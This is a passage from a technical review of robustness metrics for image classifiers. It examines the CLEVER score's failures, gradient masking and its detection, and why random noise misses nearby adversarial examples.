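CLEVER's averages are below the C&W distortions for six of the seven networks in the table. The gap is wider in the l∞ norm. For the ImageNet networks and random targets, the average score was 0.002, while I-FGSM needed a distortion of 0.010 to 0.012. These results are consistent with a valid lower bound but don't confirm one, since both attacks may have missed smaller adversarial examples.

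CLEVER clearly fails on the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST. The network's average l2 score exceeds the C&W distortion for all three kinds of target: 3.312 against 2.349 for the least likely class, 2.565 against 1.923 for a random one and 1.583 against 1.404 for the runner-up. The scores also rank the defended and ordinary networks in the wrong order. The defended network's score for the least likely class is 2.6 times the ordinary network's, but C&W needed slightly smaller changes to fool the defended network. Weng and colleagues nevertheless count the higher score as evidence that the defence works.

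The same tables contain two more average CLEVER scores above the C&W distortion, both for runner-up targets on the networks with one hidden layer. The score is 0.599 and the distortion 0.262 for CIFAR-10, and 1.383 and 1.128 for MNIST. These networks use softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the finite number of gradients in a ReLU network can't explain these scores. But the figures may contain a reporting error. The scores hardly change from one target to another, although the attack distortions do, and in a separate untargeted test both networks' scores were below the attack distortions.

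Averages can also hide failures on individual images. For Inception-v3, the l2 score exceeded the C&W distortion for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50 the share was at most 4%, and in the l∞ norm no ImageNet score exceeded an attack's distortion. Weng and colleagues note that the excesses on Inception-v3 were fairly small. These percentages include only the errors that this attack exposed, and a better attack could expose more.

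Weng and colleagues also take the small gaps between score and distortion as a sign that C&W is close to the best possible l2 attack. This reasoning is circular, because a small gap would show this only if the score were known to be a lower bound.

### Checks against exact constants

Attacks test the final score, but testing the estimate of L itself requires the true value. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) calculated this value for small networks in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. Their method, LipMIP, describes the network and its backpropagation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit has a variable for whether it is on or off, and a standard solver finds the largest gradient norm.

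They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 units, to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, and computed L in l∞ balls of radius 0.1 around random points. They also trained networks on synthetic data with ten inputs, and computed L over the whole range of inputs. CLEVER used its usual 512,000 gradients. The table gives each estimate's mean error.

| Method | Relation to L | MNIST | Synthetic data |
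|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | never above | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | either side | −37% | +28% |
| Linear-programming relaxation | never below | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | never below | +63% | +388% |

On MNIST, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the plain maximum and also fitted a curve, but its error was only five percentage points lower. The error is also dangerous because it overstates the bound, since an L that is 37% too low makes g/L 59% too high. The score might still be below the minimum distortion, because the bound is conservative in other ways, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is.

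On the synthetic data, the error has the opposite sign. No sampled gradient norm can exceed L, so any overestimate of L must come from the fitted curve. Because the error can go in either direction, adding a fixed allowance cannot correct CLEVER.

In further tests with l1 perturbations, CLEVER underestimated L by 38% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, by 27% at a radius of 0.2, and by 13% on untrained random networks. On synthetic data, the published table gives CLEVER an error of zero and the exact method an error of 4%, so the two rows were probably swapped. Jordan and Dimakis also followed a network through training and found that the estimators' absolute errors grew. A change in the score during training may therefore partly reflect a change in the error.

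The last two methods in the table give valid upper bounds on L, so the distances computed from them are certified. FastLip, which several of CLEVER's inventors helped to develop, took about two milliseconds per MNIST ball, while CLEVER took 21 seconds. FastLip's mean error on MNIST would make the certified distance 39% too short, but no adversarial example can lie within that distance. For a network this small, there is no reason to prefer CLEVER.

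Jordan and Dimakis don't expect their exact method to scale to the largest image classifiers, so it can't check the ImageNet scores. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L for every ReLU network, in either the l1 or the l∞ norm, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The theorem doesn't cover CLEVER, which is randomised, but CLEVER has no accuracy guarantee either.

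### Second-order CLEVER

The original bound assumes that the steepest gradient in the ball applies all the way from x₀, even if the gradient at x₀ is small. Weng and colleagues' follow-up paper uses the gradient at x₀ and estimates only how fast it can grow. This requires a twice-differentiable network, such as one with tanh units, which excludes ReLU networks.

Let b be the gradient's dual norm at x₀, and let A be the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. After a perturbation of size r, the lead is at least g − br − Ar²/2. This stays positive as long as r is below

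( −b + √(b² + 2Ag) ) / A,

or below R, if that is smaller. In the example with a margin of 4 and a radius of 0.5, suppose that b is 6 and A is 10. The second-order bound is then 0.48, whereas the first-order bound with L = 10 was 0.4. The gradient at x₀ is known exactly, but A is again the endpoint of a reverse Weibull law fitted to samples, with all the same difficulties.

Weng and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10. For runner-up targets, the second-order score was larger on 82% of images, but the averages were close, at 0.026 for second-order and 0.024 for first-order. For random targets, the first-order score was larger on 76% of images and averaged 0.049, against 0.036 for second-order. All these averages were well below the C&W distortions, which were 0.101 for runner-up targets and 0.264 for random targets. A larger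 score is better only if it is still a lower bound on the minimum distortion. Without the exact minimum distortions, we can't tell from this comparison which score is more accurate.

### The score in 2026

Researchers now use CLEVER mainly to rank models, which doesn't require a valid lower bound. If every score were twice as large as it should be, the ranking would still be right. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often CLEVER ranks two models in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack. They used ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, and 500 gradients per photograph instead of 512,000.

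Across six comparisons of image classifiers, including some that match images to text, CLEVER agreed with the attack on 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful given how few images were used, though some pairs were easy because the groups ranged from undefended models to strongly defended ones.

The extreme value fit contributed little to this result. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the margin divided by the gradient norm at the image itself, which needs only one gradient. It agreed with the attack on 79% of pairs and ran at least eight times as fast. CLEVER might do better with its full number of samples, but the simpler score is a reasonable starting point for someone who only wants a rough ranking.

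On five models that answer questions about images in free text, CLEVER's agreement fell to 43%, slightly worse than guessing. These models have no fixed list of classes and therefore no margin, so Wang and colleagues substituted a measure of the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This result is better evidence about CLEVER's scope than about its accuracy on classifiers.

CLEVER scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) reports scores for four image classifiers using a maximum radius of 0.1, so no score can exceed 0.1. The 2018 experiments allowed scores up to 5.

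CLEVER is well established, but the 2018 tables and the exact constants don't support calling its score reliable as a lower bound. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) nonetheless describes CLEVER as a "reliable and well-established measure" and uses similar quantities to predict how hard an attack will be. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, presents the endpoint of the reverse Weibull law as the way to obtain the largest gradient norm.

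In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) list CLEVER among their certified robustness metrics, but their formula is the average distance between pairs of data samples from the same class. It contains no gradient, margin or classifier, so it would give the same score to every model tested on those samples. They report scores below 1.5 for network reconnaissance attacks and above 8.0 for password guessing, and treat the low scores as a sign of vulnerability.

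## How gradient masking defeats CLEVER

A classifier masks its gradients when they are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. CLEVER uses the largest gradient norm it samples to estimate how far an input can safely be perturbed. If masking makes every sampled gradient zero, the network appears flat and gets the highest possible score, however fragile it is.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses "gradient masking" for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, and shows how to bypass them. The attacker queries the classifier for labels, trains a substitute network on those labels, and uses the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples, many of which also fool the original. The paper tests an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of 0.15. Attacks with changes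 of 0.3 fooled it 10% of the time when they used its own gradients, but 39% when they used a substitute's. This gap is hard to explain unless the network's own gradients were misleading.

By 2018 masking was common among published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

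Masking takes several forms, and they don't all raise a CLEVER score.

| Form | Example of a cause | Sampled gradients | Likely effect on CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat steps | rounding every pixel | zero | score too high |
| Saturated outputs | probabilities that round to 0 or 1 | zero or tiny | score too high |
| Noise | random changes to the image before classification | erratic, often large | score too low |
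| Misdirection | training on single-step attacks | large but unhelpful | score too low |

The last column follows because CLEVER uses only the length of a gradient, not its direction. A gradient that points the wrong way can make an attack fail, but it misleads CLEVER only if it is also too short. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) provides some indirect evidence. One CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step attacks kept 88.5% accuracy against a single-step attack but fell to zero against PGD, which takes many steps. Its average gradient norm was 0.74, compared with 0.02 for a network trained on PGD examples. (These are gradients of the training loss at the original image, whereas CLEVER samples gradients of the margin.) Masking of this kind would probably lower a CLEVER score.

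### The staircase

Goodfellow, who was one of Papernot's co-authors, built his 2018 counterexample from flat steps. Take a fragile classifier f and put a function in front of it that rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255.

The new classifier is f(h(x)). An ordinary image file stores each pixel at one of 256 levels, all multiples of 1/255, so h leaves the image unchanged. On such images, the new classifier therefore has the same accuracy as f and misclassifies the same adversarial examples.

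CLEVER, however, samples pixel values from a continuous range. The output is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero, and a random sample lands on a jump with probability zero. All 512,000 gradients and 500 batch maxima are therefore zero, which leaves no curve to fit. The estimate of L is zero, so g/L is infinite and the score is the cap R, which was 5 in the original experiments. For comparison, the C&W attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at average l2 distances of 0.19 to 0.84, depending on the target class.

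The theorem behind CLEVER instead guarantees a distance of zero, because f(h(x)) jumps and so has no finite L. Since h rounds up, an arbitrarily small increase lifts a pixel by a whole step. If raising some pixels by 1/255 changes f's prediction, h reduces the actual minimum distortion to almost zero, while the CLEVER score rises to its maximum.

Researchers had already proposed one such defence, thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, its inventors' own attack left accuracy at 50% for l∞ changes of up to 0.031, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero.

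### Ramps too narrow to sample

The theorem behind CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant L, which the plain staircase lacks because of its jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep straight ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction r of each step, the slope is 1/r on the ramp and zero elsewhere, so L is very large but finite, and the theorem applies.

Ramps of width r = 0.2, which Goodfellow uses in his illustration, are too wide to defeat CLEVER on a CIFAR-10 image. He gives the probability of a zero derivative as 1 − r, but that holds for a single pixel. The whole gradient is zero only if all 3,072 pixels are on flat parts, which has probability (1 − r)³⁰⁷². With r = 0.2, about 614 pixels in each sample would be on ramps, where the derivatives are five times as large as those of f. The l2 norm of the sampled gradient would typically be about √5,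 or 2.2, times that of f, so CLEVER would give this network a lower score than f.

To fool CLEVER, the ramps must escape all 512,000 samples. A sample from an l2 ball of radius 5 moves a typical pixel by 0.09, or about 23 steps, so its position within a step is practically random. The chance that no pixel in any sample lands on a ramp is

(1 − r)^(512,000 × 3,072) ≈ exp( −1.57 × 10⁹ r ).

For a 99% chance that no pixel lands on a ramp, r must be about 6.4 × 10⁻¹². The ramp is then 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If even one pixel landed on a ramp, its derivative would be about 10¹¹ times as large as in f, and the score would normally fall to almost zero.

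Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent such a ramp over most of the brightness range. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring representable numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, more than two million times the width of the ramp. Almost every ramp falls between two of these numbers, so the computer evaluates the plain staircase. The narrow ramps would fit in 64-bit arithmetic, but neural networks seldom use it. Widening the ramps to 6 × 10⁻⁸ doesn't help, because about one sample in 20 would then land on a ramp. The ramps show that the objection holds even for functions that satisfy CLEVER's conditions, but in practice an evaluator would encounter the plain staircase.

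Evaluators often use far fewer samples. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* estimates each image's CLEVER score from 100 points, and a sample that small would miss ramps 5,120 times as wide just as easily.

### Errors in the same direction

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and CLEVER was meant to supply the lower bound that attacks can't. Goodfellow's wider complaint is that masked gradients that make an attack fail can also make CLEVER's estimate too high. The two results then agree, and an evaluator may take the agreement for confirmation even though both have the same cause.

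Goodfellow points out that a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method doesn't apply to it. Numerical error can cause this failure even if nobody adds a staircase. For example, a sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, that output rounds to exactly 1 once the input exceeds about 17, and the usual formula for the derivative then gives zero.

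He further argues that, because computers round every number, any function they evaluate is either constant or has jumps, so no real network meets CLEVER's conditions. This argument is too broad, because backpropagation applies the derivative formula of each layer rather than measuring the tiny jumps that rounding produces. For most layers, that gives a good approximation to the gradient of the smooth function the network is meant to compute. Rounding matters when it turns one of those derivatives into zero, or when the network itself contains a rounding step.

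### The reply from CLEVER's inventors

Weng and colleagues replied in a follow-up paper that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated". They pointed out that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, so it avoids saturation in the softmax function that converts those scores into probabilities.

Later work on attacks shows that this is a real advantage. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot.

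None of these networks has a defence, yet for one of them all 1,000 test bubbles produced a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of a PGD attack. In a worked example from a similar network, the raw scores for "filled" and "empty" are 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax probability of "empty" is about 10⁻⁴³, which the computation rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is proportional to the error in the probabilities, so it is zero too.

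With that loss, a strong gradient attack never fooled the first network, even when it could change every pixel to any value. When the attack instead used the difference between the two raw scores, which is the margin whose gradient CLEVER samples, accuracy fell to 50% at l∞ changes of 64/255 and to zero with unlimited changes.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem more generally. Cross-entropy multiplies the useful part of the gradient by the total probability of the wrong classes, which shrinks exponentially as the leading class's score rises above the others. Yu, Xu and colleagues correct this by rescaling the raw scores before computing the loss. CLEVER doesn't need this correction because it uses the gradient of the margin between raw scores, which doesn't contain that factor. But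 using raw scores bypasses only the final softmax, so it doesn't help with Goodfellow's example, where the sigmoid units are inside the network.

Weng and colleagues also argue that random sampling helps CLEVER avoid masking that flattens the function only very close to an image. This is plausible, since nearly all the samples are far from the image, but random sampling doesn't help if the function is flat farther out. The bounded-ReLU network for MNIST, whose targeted CLEVER scores exceeded the distances at which C&W succeeded, may be an example. Its units stop responding once they reach their cap, and large perturbations may push many units to that cap. SLOPE, which compares a network's scores without using gradients, also estimated a safe distance about three to five times as large for this network as for the ordinary one, depending on the target class. This suggests that the bounded network's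 scores really vary less across the ball.

For the staircase itself, Weng and colleagues adopt Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues had invented to attack such defences. BPDA runs the network normally in the forward direction but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. A staircase changes an image very little, so h(x) ≈ x, and the simplest approximation treats h as if it did nothing:

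∇f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = h(x).

CLEVER with BPDA samples an image x, rounds it to h(x), and backpropagates through f only as far as h(x). It records the norm of the resulting gradient as the gradient norm at x. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

### The DenseNet test

Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, using 100 images and computing 204,800 gradients for each score. One defence reduced each colour channel from eight bits to three, which makes a much coarser staircase than Goodfellow's. The other compressed the image as a JPEG at 75% quality. The table gives the average l2 scores and the C&W distortion for the same images.

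| Target class | No defence | Three-bit colour | JPEG | C&W distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising to 5. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither defence makes the network intrinsically more robust. Earlier attacks by Athalye and colleagues support this conclusion, since they used BPDA to circumvent both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression on another ImageNet network.

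The test doesn't show that the repaired scores are lower bounds. Weng and colleagues report a single C&W distortion for each target class, not one for each defence, so we can't tell how small a distortion an attack adapted to the defended networks would have found.

The theorem doesn't guarantee robustness here either, because BPDA estimates the Lipschitz constant of f, and the classifier under test is f(h(x)). Rounding can push two nearby images apart by up to one step in every pixel, so even with the exact L for f, the guaranteed distance is only g/L minus the largest shift that rounding can add. For an ImageNet photograph in the l2 norm, that shift is √150,528/255, or about 1.5, for the 255-step staircase and about 49 for three-bit colour. All the scores in the table are below 0.5, so subtracting either shift leaves no guarantee. If an attacker can submit only ordinary 8-bit images, however,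 the 255-step staircase doesn't change them, and the guarantee for f still holds.

### What the repair requires

BPDA works when the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradients and has a good approximation to it. Weng and colleagues accept this condition because they intend CLEVER for a network's own designers, and they say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". This answers Goodfellow's objection well when the designer has deliberately added a rounding layer.

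This answer is weaker when a designer has masked the gradients by accident. The ballot networks had no suspicious layer to replace, and many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke came from researchers who believed the defences worked.

The repair also makes CLEVER less independent of attacks, which was one of its main selling points. In the original paper, Weng and colleagues call the score "attack-agnostic" and suggest using it as a security checkpoint against attacks not yet invented. The formula still contains no attack, but the evaluator must choose the right approximation for each defence, which is the same work an attacker does, using a method borrowed from the attack literature. Running the attack as well then takes little extra effort, and if it succeeds, it gives a true upper bound on the minimum distortion.

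A recent defence shows how much an attack's success can depend on replacing the right layer. "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers with an operation called CrossMax. AutoAttack, a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that to 11%. The largest single drop, from 54% to 33%, came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version, and using the resulting adversarial images against the real defence. Averaging gradients over the defence's random noise, taking more steps and changing the loss accounted for most of the remaining drop.

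Their first version of the attack had a bug, found by the defence's inventor, that allowed perturbations ten times too large. They now save the final images and check them with a separate program. A CLEVER score can't be checked this way because it doesn't come with an image that someone else could test.

### Checks that reveal masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

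- single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps;
- attacks without gradients succeed more often than attacks with them;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these signs can appear if the gradient attack works properly. For example, an attacker can always ignore gradients, so having them should never make an attack worse. The last sign is clear in the ballot networks. When the l∞ limit of a cross-entropy attack on one of them increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the network's accuracy rose from 17% to 65%.

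An attack can show none of these signs and still be weak. AutoAttack was meant to make evaluation more reliable, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many apparently robust models did much worse under it. But AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples in the ensemble defence. A more direct check is to test the evaluation on a network with a known weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a method that retrains a network's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation code found that example only 60% of the time. The same method could test CLEVER, since a score larger than the known distance would be wrong.

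Gomes looked for measurements of how strongly a network masks its gradients that would take less computation, and tested them on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two most successful compares the direction of a single-step attack with that of a ten-step PGD attack. The directions should be similar if the gradient at the image reliably indicates which way to perturb it. At an l∞ limit of 8/255, their cosine similarity was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for the masked network trained on single-step attacks. The other measures how much PGD changes direction from one step to the next.

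These measurements can't identify masking on their own. Two ordinary undefended networks had similarities of 0.06 and 0.07, as low as the masked network's, so a low value suggests masking only if the network also appears robust. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture and must be compared with those of a robust network of the same type.

Other checks test whether the gradient contains any information. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes. Replacing one compression model's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the original gradient was no better than noise. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope that backpropagation predicts with the slope measured between two nearby points. This comparison would detect a staircase if the points were far enough apart to straddle some of its steps. It would miss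 a network whose gradients are correct at each point but misdirect an attack, which single-step training can produce.

No single procedure yet covers every kind of system. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls the problem "still evolving" and cites defences that clean images with a diffusion model, for which standard software had computed the wrong gradients.

CLEVER could detect its worst failures without extra queries. It must run the network on each sampled image to compute a gradient, so it already has the network's scores at all 512,000 points. If CLEVER returns its maximum, R, that implies no adversarial example lies within R. Every sample lies within R, so a single misclassified sample refutes this. The network's scores also limit how small L can be, because two scores can't differ by more than L times the distance between the images. For a staircase function, CLEVER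 estimates L as zero, but the scores differ between samples, which couldn't happen if L were zero.

This second check would miss milder masking. If the margin is roughly linear, the steepest of 512,000 slopes measured from an MNIST image to random samples is typically only about a sixth of the gradient's length. If a network made its sampled gradients four times too small, they would still be larger than the measured slopes, and its CLEVER score could be four times too high.

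## Why random perturbations miss small adversarial regions

Masked gradients don't affect an estimator that tests random perturbations using only the model's labels or scores. But when an image has thousands of pixel values, the estimator can miss adversarial examples close to the original image, because they can fill almost none of the ball it samples from.

### A flat boundary at half the radius

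Suppose an attacker can perturb a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, within an l2 ball of radius r. The decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is a flat plane at distance r/2 from the image, and the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond it. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the plane reaches it with half the allowed perturbation.

The misclassified part of the ball is a spherical cap. To find its volume, cut the ball into thin slices parallel to the plane. The slice at distance ur from the centre is a ball with one dimension fewer and radius r√(1 − u²), so its volume is proportional to (1 − u²)^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of input values. If the plane is at distance hr, the cap's share of the ball is

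∫ₕ¹ (1 − u²)^((d−1)/2) du / ∫₋₁¹ (1 − u²)^((d−1)/2) du.

We can find an upper limit on the cap's share of the ball's volume without the integrals. The cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius r√(1 − h²), centred on the middle of the cap's flat face, so its share is at most (1 − h²)^(d/2). With h = 1/2 and d = 3,072, this limit is (3/4)¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁹². The integrals give 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

A cap that starts at half the radius fills 20% of a disc and 16% of a three-dimensional ball, but only 4 × 10⁻⁸ of a ball in 100 dimensions. The share shrinks because a random perturbation spreads its length over all the dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, it typically moves the image only about r/55 towards the plane. The table shows how quickly the misclassified share falls as the plane moves away from the image.

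| Distance to the plane | Misclassified share of the ball |
|---|---|
| 0.05r | 0.3% |
| 0.1r | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.2r | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.385r | 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 0.5r | 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |

Plain sampling is practical only for the first row. Multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities, down to a floor, P_min, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in the robust-training experiment by Webb and colleagues. With that floor, even a run whose particles move perfectly returns zero for any flat boundary farther away than about 0.385r, including the plane at r/2.

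That experiment used l∞ balls around MNIST digits. If every pixel affects the score equally, a flat boundary at half the radius of such a ball cuts off about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume, which is also below the floor.

Larger images make the gap wider. Under the same assumptions, a photograph can correctly pass Tit and colleagues' ImageNet test, at a radius of 0.02 and a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, even though a change of 0.00024 per pixel is enough to fool the network. That change is less than a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

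### How much larger random noise must be

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out the general relation between random and adversarial perturbations. They chose a random direction and asked how far the image must move along it, forwards or backwards, before the label changes.

Let Δ be the l2 distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary, and let a be the component of a random unit vector towards the boundary. Along this vector, the image must move a distance of Δ/|a| to reach the boundary. In d dimensions |a| is typically about 1/√d, so random noise has to be about √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

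The theorem bounds the required distance only loosely, because some random directions point much more directly at the boundary than others. With one competing class, it guarantees with 90% probability that the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times √d Δ, and these constants don't depend on d.

The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. For the result to hold for random noise in 3,072 dimensions, with the constants above, the radius of that ball must be at least 17 million times Δ. The two-dimensional sections they drew of real boundaries looked nearly flat except where boundaries between different pairs of classes met. But the curvature they estimated from one set of sections satisfied only a much weaker version of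 the condition.

In that weaker version, an attacker who can search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation of about √(d/m) Δ. With a random 1% of the dimensions, that is about 10Δ, compared with √d Δ for a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction. The smallest of these subspaces, on MNIST, still gave the attacker about eight dimensions to search, so the experiment didn't test pure noise.

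Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested pure noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*. Their theory requires the decision boundary to lie between two parallel planes throughout the region around the image that the noise can reach. That region typically extends about √d times as far from the image as the closest adversarial example.

For l∞ noise, the factor also depends on how many pixels affect the label. It is of order √d when the classifier's weights are spread across the pixels like random numbers. If a single pixel decides the label, the factor is about 1, because random noise can change that pixel almost as much as an attacker can.

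A formula with one constant fitted on a linear MNIST classifier was used to predict how much noise VGG-19, an ImageNet network, would tolerate. The predictions matched measurements on 200 photographs well. For uniform l∞ noise, the formula implies that 1.5% of samples fail once the radius is about 160 times the minimum distortion. The minimum distortions came from an attack, which can overestimate them, so the true ratio could be larger.

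### What failures under noise imply

Conversely, if random noise often causes errors, there must be errors close to the original input. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compactly a set of given probability can be arranged.

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let μ be the share of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is less than one half, then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most

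−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The inequality holds for any classifier, and a flat boundary is the best case, in which the median distance equals the limit.

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy CIFAR-10 images. The noise typically has an l2 norm of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ = 0.23 of an error, which is about 1/24 of their typical distance from the original image.

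Reducing the error rate raises this limit very slowly. At one error in a million it is 0.48, and at one in 10¹⁵ it is 0.79, still only a seventh of the typical size of the noise. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the nearest error can be closer than this even when the error rate is low. By the 3/N bound, ten thousand noisy copies without a failure put the error rate below 0.0003. A flat boundary would then be at least 0.34 from the original image, but a small misclassified region could lie 0.05 away without any of the copies landing in it.

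The inequality also applies to noisy images, and its conclusion can be false for the original image. For example, a classifier could be right within a distance of 5.71 from the original and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of the noisy images, and a typical noisy image would be only 0.16 from an error, while the original would be 5.71 from one.

Ordinary networks don't seem to behave like this. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with and without special training. They compared the noise level σ that causes a 1% error rate with the distance from the original image to the closest error PGD could find. For most images, this distance was close to 2.33σ, the value for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors farther away than a flat boundary would put them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had earlier made a related argument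 in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using synthetic data without added noise.

An individual image can depart far from the rule. For one ImageNet photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the closest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues let the attack target any wrong class, it found an image that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. The rate of one kind of error is therefore a poor guide to how close another kind may be.

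MNIST is a more serious exception. A network trained on adversarial examples withstood small l∞ perturbations better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under noise that corrupts a fifth of the pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a strongly nonlinear decision boundary, since the network appears to have learned to threshold its input pixels. Choosing the network with higher accuracy in noise would therefore mean choosing the one that is easier to attack.

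Noise can still expose masked gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that mask gradients, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moves a nearly flat boundary away from the image should reduce errors in noise, so the lack of improvement suggested, without any gradient computation, that these defences had not moved the boundary.

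### Noise scores beside attack scores

PRBench lets readers compare both kinds of robustness on the same networks. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The noise columns give the average share of uniform l∞ samples that keep the correct label.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
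|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| With PGD examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

(The noise scores cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack scores cover all test images.)

Adding noise during training eliminated more than 60% of the failures at radius 0.03 but gave no measurable protection against AutoAttack. Even with standard training, about 90% of the correctly classified images kept their label in at least 99% of samples, so the high noise scores don't come from a few very robust images.

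Testing with a single attack can also overestimate robustness. Another network, trained to do well on the worst of its random samples, scored 98.67% under noise at radius 0.03 and kept 33% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. At radius 0.03, it raised the noise score by only two points, compared with a 46-point gain under attack. Noise at radius 0.12 separates the standard and adversarially trained networks much better, as expected from the √d result, since noise has to be much larger than an attack to reach the same boundary. But larger noise isn't a substitute for an attack, because the noise-trained network still scored 70% at that radius.

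### Thin caps and isolated pockets

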